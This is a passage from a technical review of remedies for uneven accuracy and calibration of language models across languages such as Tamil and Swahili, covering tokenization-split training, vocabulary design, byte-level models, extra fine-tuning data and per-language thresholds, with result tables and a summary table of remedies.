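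Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was 94.0% with the usual split into tokens and 29.8 points lower with random splits. After fine-tuning on varied splits, its accuracy was 96.2% with the usual split and 0.6 points lower with random splits. This training also protected against attacks that search for the most harmful split, which cut accuracy to 6.1% for the ordinary model but only to 69.6% for a model trained on varied splits. Running the model takes no more compute than before.

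The benefit in other languages looks much smaller. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all the languages in their study. The table compares training on 30 identical copies of each question with training on 30 copies split into tokens in different ways.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, usual split | Accuracy, random splits | Accuracy, single characters |
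|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

Most of the improvement came from repeating the questions. Varying the splits added about one point. The relative loss from random splits was 8.6%, against 8.5% before fine-tuning, so Qwen3 remained about as dependent on its usual split, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the method effective.

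The main experiments in both studies measured accuracy, so the effect on confidence is uncertain. A Tamil speaker would benefit only if the training also helped the model handle the usual tokenization, which splits Tamil text into very small pieces.

### Fairer vocabularies and byte-level models

Giving a language more tokens of its own means its text can be encoded in fewer tokens, which makes the model cheaper to use and reduces the distortion from averaging. But the model needs enough training text to learn the new tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* found that adding tokens without adding training text made predictions in Tamil worse.

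A model that reads bytes has no vocabulary to divide between languages. It still needs more steps for a Tamil character than for an English letter, so sums and averages over its predictions remain hard to compare across languages. Phan and colleagues note that attempts to do without tokenizers had shown limited success by 2024, partly because tokens let a model process more text with the same amount of computation. The *TokSuite* experiment measured its byte-level model's accuracy but not its confidence.

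### Adding training data or choosing another model

If the main problem is that the model knows too little Tamil, the direct remedy is to train it on more Tamil. Du and colleagues fine-tuned models on 24,000 examples, replacing some of the English ones with Tamil or Swahili. The table shows how many points lower the models' accuracy was in each language than in English.

| Examples in the tested language | Qwen3.8, Tamil | Qwen3.8, Swahili | Gemma 4, Tamil |
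|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 8,000 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 |

Fine-tuning on Tamil examples helped only the model that was weak in Tamil, and most of the benefit came from the first 2,000 examples. The choice of tasks the examples came from made little difference, and retraining all of the model's parameters worked no better than training a small add-on. Qwen3.8 still lost at least about 12 points in Tamil with every mix of examples, whereas Gemma 4 lost only 4 before any fine-tuning. A developer with many Tamil users would therefore gain more by starting from Gemma 4 than by collecting thousands of examples for Qwen3.8.

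English examples can also help in Tamil. Adding English maths problems, with no Tamil ones, raised Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil maths from 56% to 84%. But adding English examples of judging search results lowered its accuracy on that task in Tamil from 94% to 67%. English accuracy changed by no more than three points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the drop.

Tuning changed confidence more readily than accuracy, but not every technique worked. Label smoothing had greatly reduced calibration error in experiments by Huang and colleagues, but here overconfidence outside English grew by 1.8 points with it and 1.1 points without it, a difference small enough to be noise.

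Training on every language that users speak can nearly equalise coverage. Yao and colleagues tested a version of XLM-R that another developer had fine-tuned on voice commands in all 51 languages. When the model answered a command correctly in both English and another language, its gate accepted the English version only 1.8 percentage points more often, compared with 8.6 to 11.7 points for the commercial models. But up to 13.9% of the answers its gate accepted were wrong, with the highest rate in Khmer. For the commercial models, this error rate never exceeded 8.2%.

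### Which remedy fits which cause

These remedies address different causes, so a developer may need several. For example, a developer who chooses a model because it handles Tamil well still needs to set an uncertainty threshold for Tamil.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each language | Confidence that means different things in different languages | About 200 to 500 labelled answers per language | Lower coverage where accuracy or ranking is worse |
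| Certified threshold | Unlucky choice of threshold from a small sample | 500 or more labelled answers per language | Languages where no threshold passes |
| Temperature for each language | Confidence that is too high or too low overall | About 500 labelled answers per language | Poor ranking and differences between tasks |
| Conformal sets for each language | Right options left out more often in some languages | At least 100 to 200 labelled answers per language | More requests without a single answer |
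| Translation into English | Weak knowledge of the user's language, and fragmented requests | A good translator for every request | Mistranslations that look certain, and missing cultural knowledge |
| Reasoning in English | Weak writing in the user's language | A changed prompt | Misread questions and errors in the final wording |
| Equal quotas | Unequal access to a larger model | Identification of the user's language | Unequal accuracy and poor selection |
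| Length correction | Scores that depend on the number of tokens | Sample answers, graded if real differences are to remain | Untested effects between languages |
| Byte-level probabilities | Prompts that stop inside a token, and models with different tokenizers | Access to all token probabilities | Differences between scripts and in knowledge |
| Training on varied splits | Dependence on one way of splitting text | Further training | Missing knowledge, and uncertain effects on confidence |
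| Fairer vocabulary | Text split into too many tokens | A new tokenizer and enough text to learn its tokens | Too little training text in scarce languages |
| More examples or a stronger base model | Weak knowledge of the language | A few thousand examples, or a change of model | Errors that still call for a threshold in each language |
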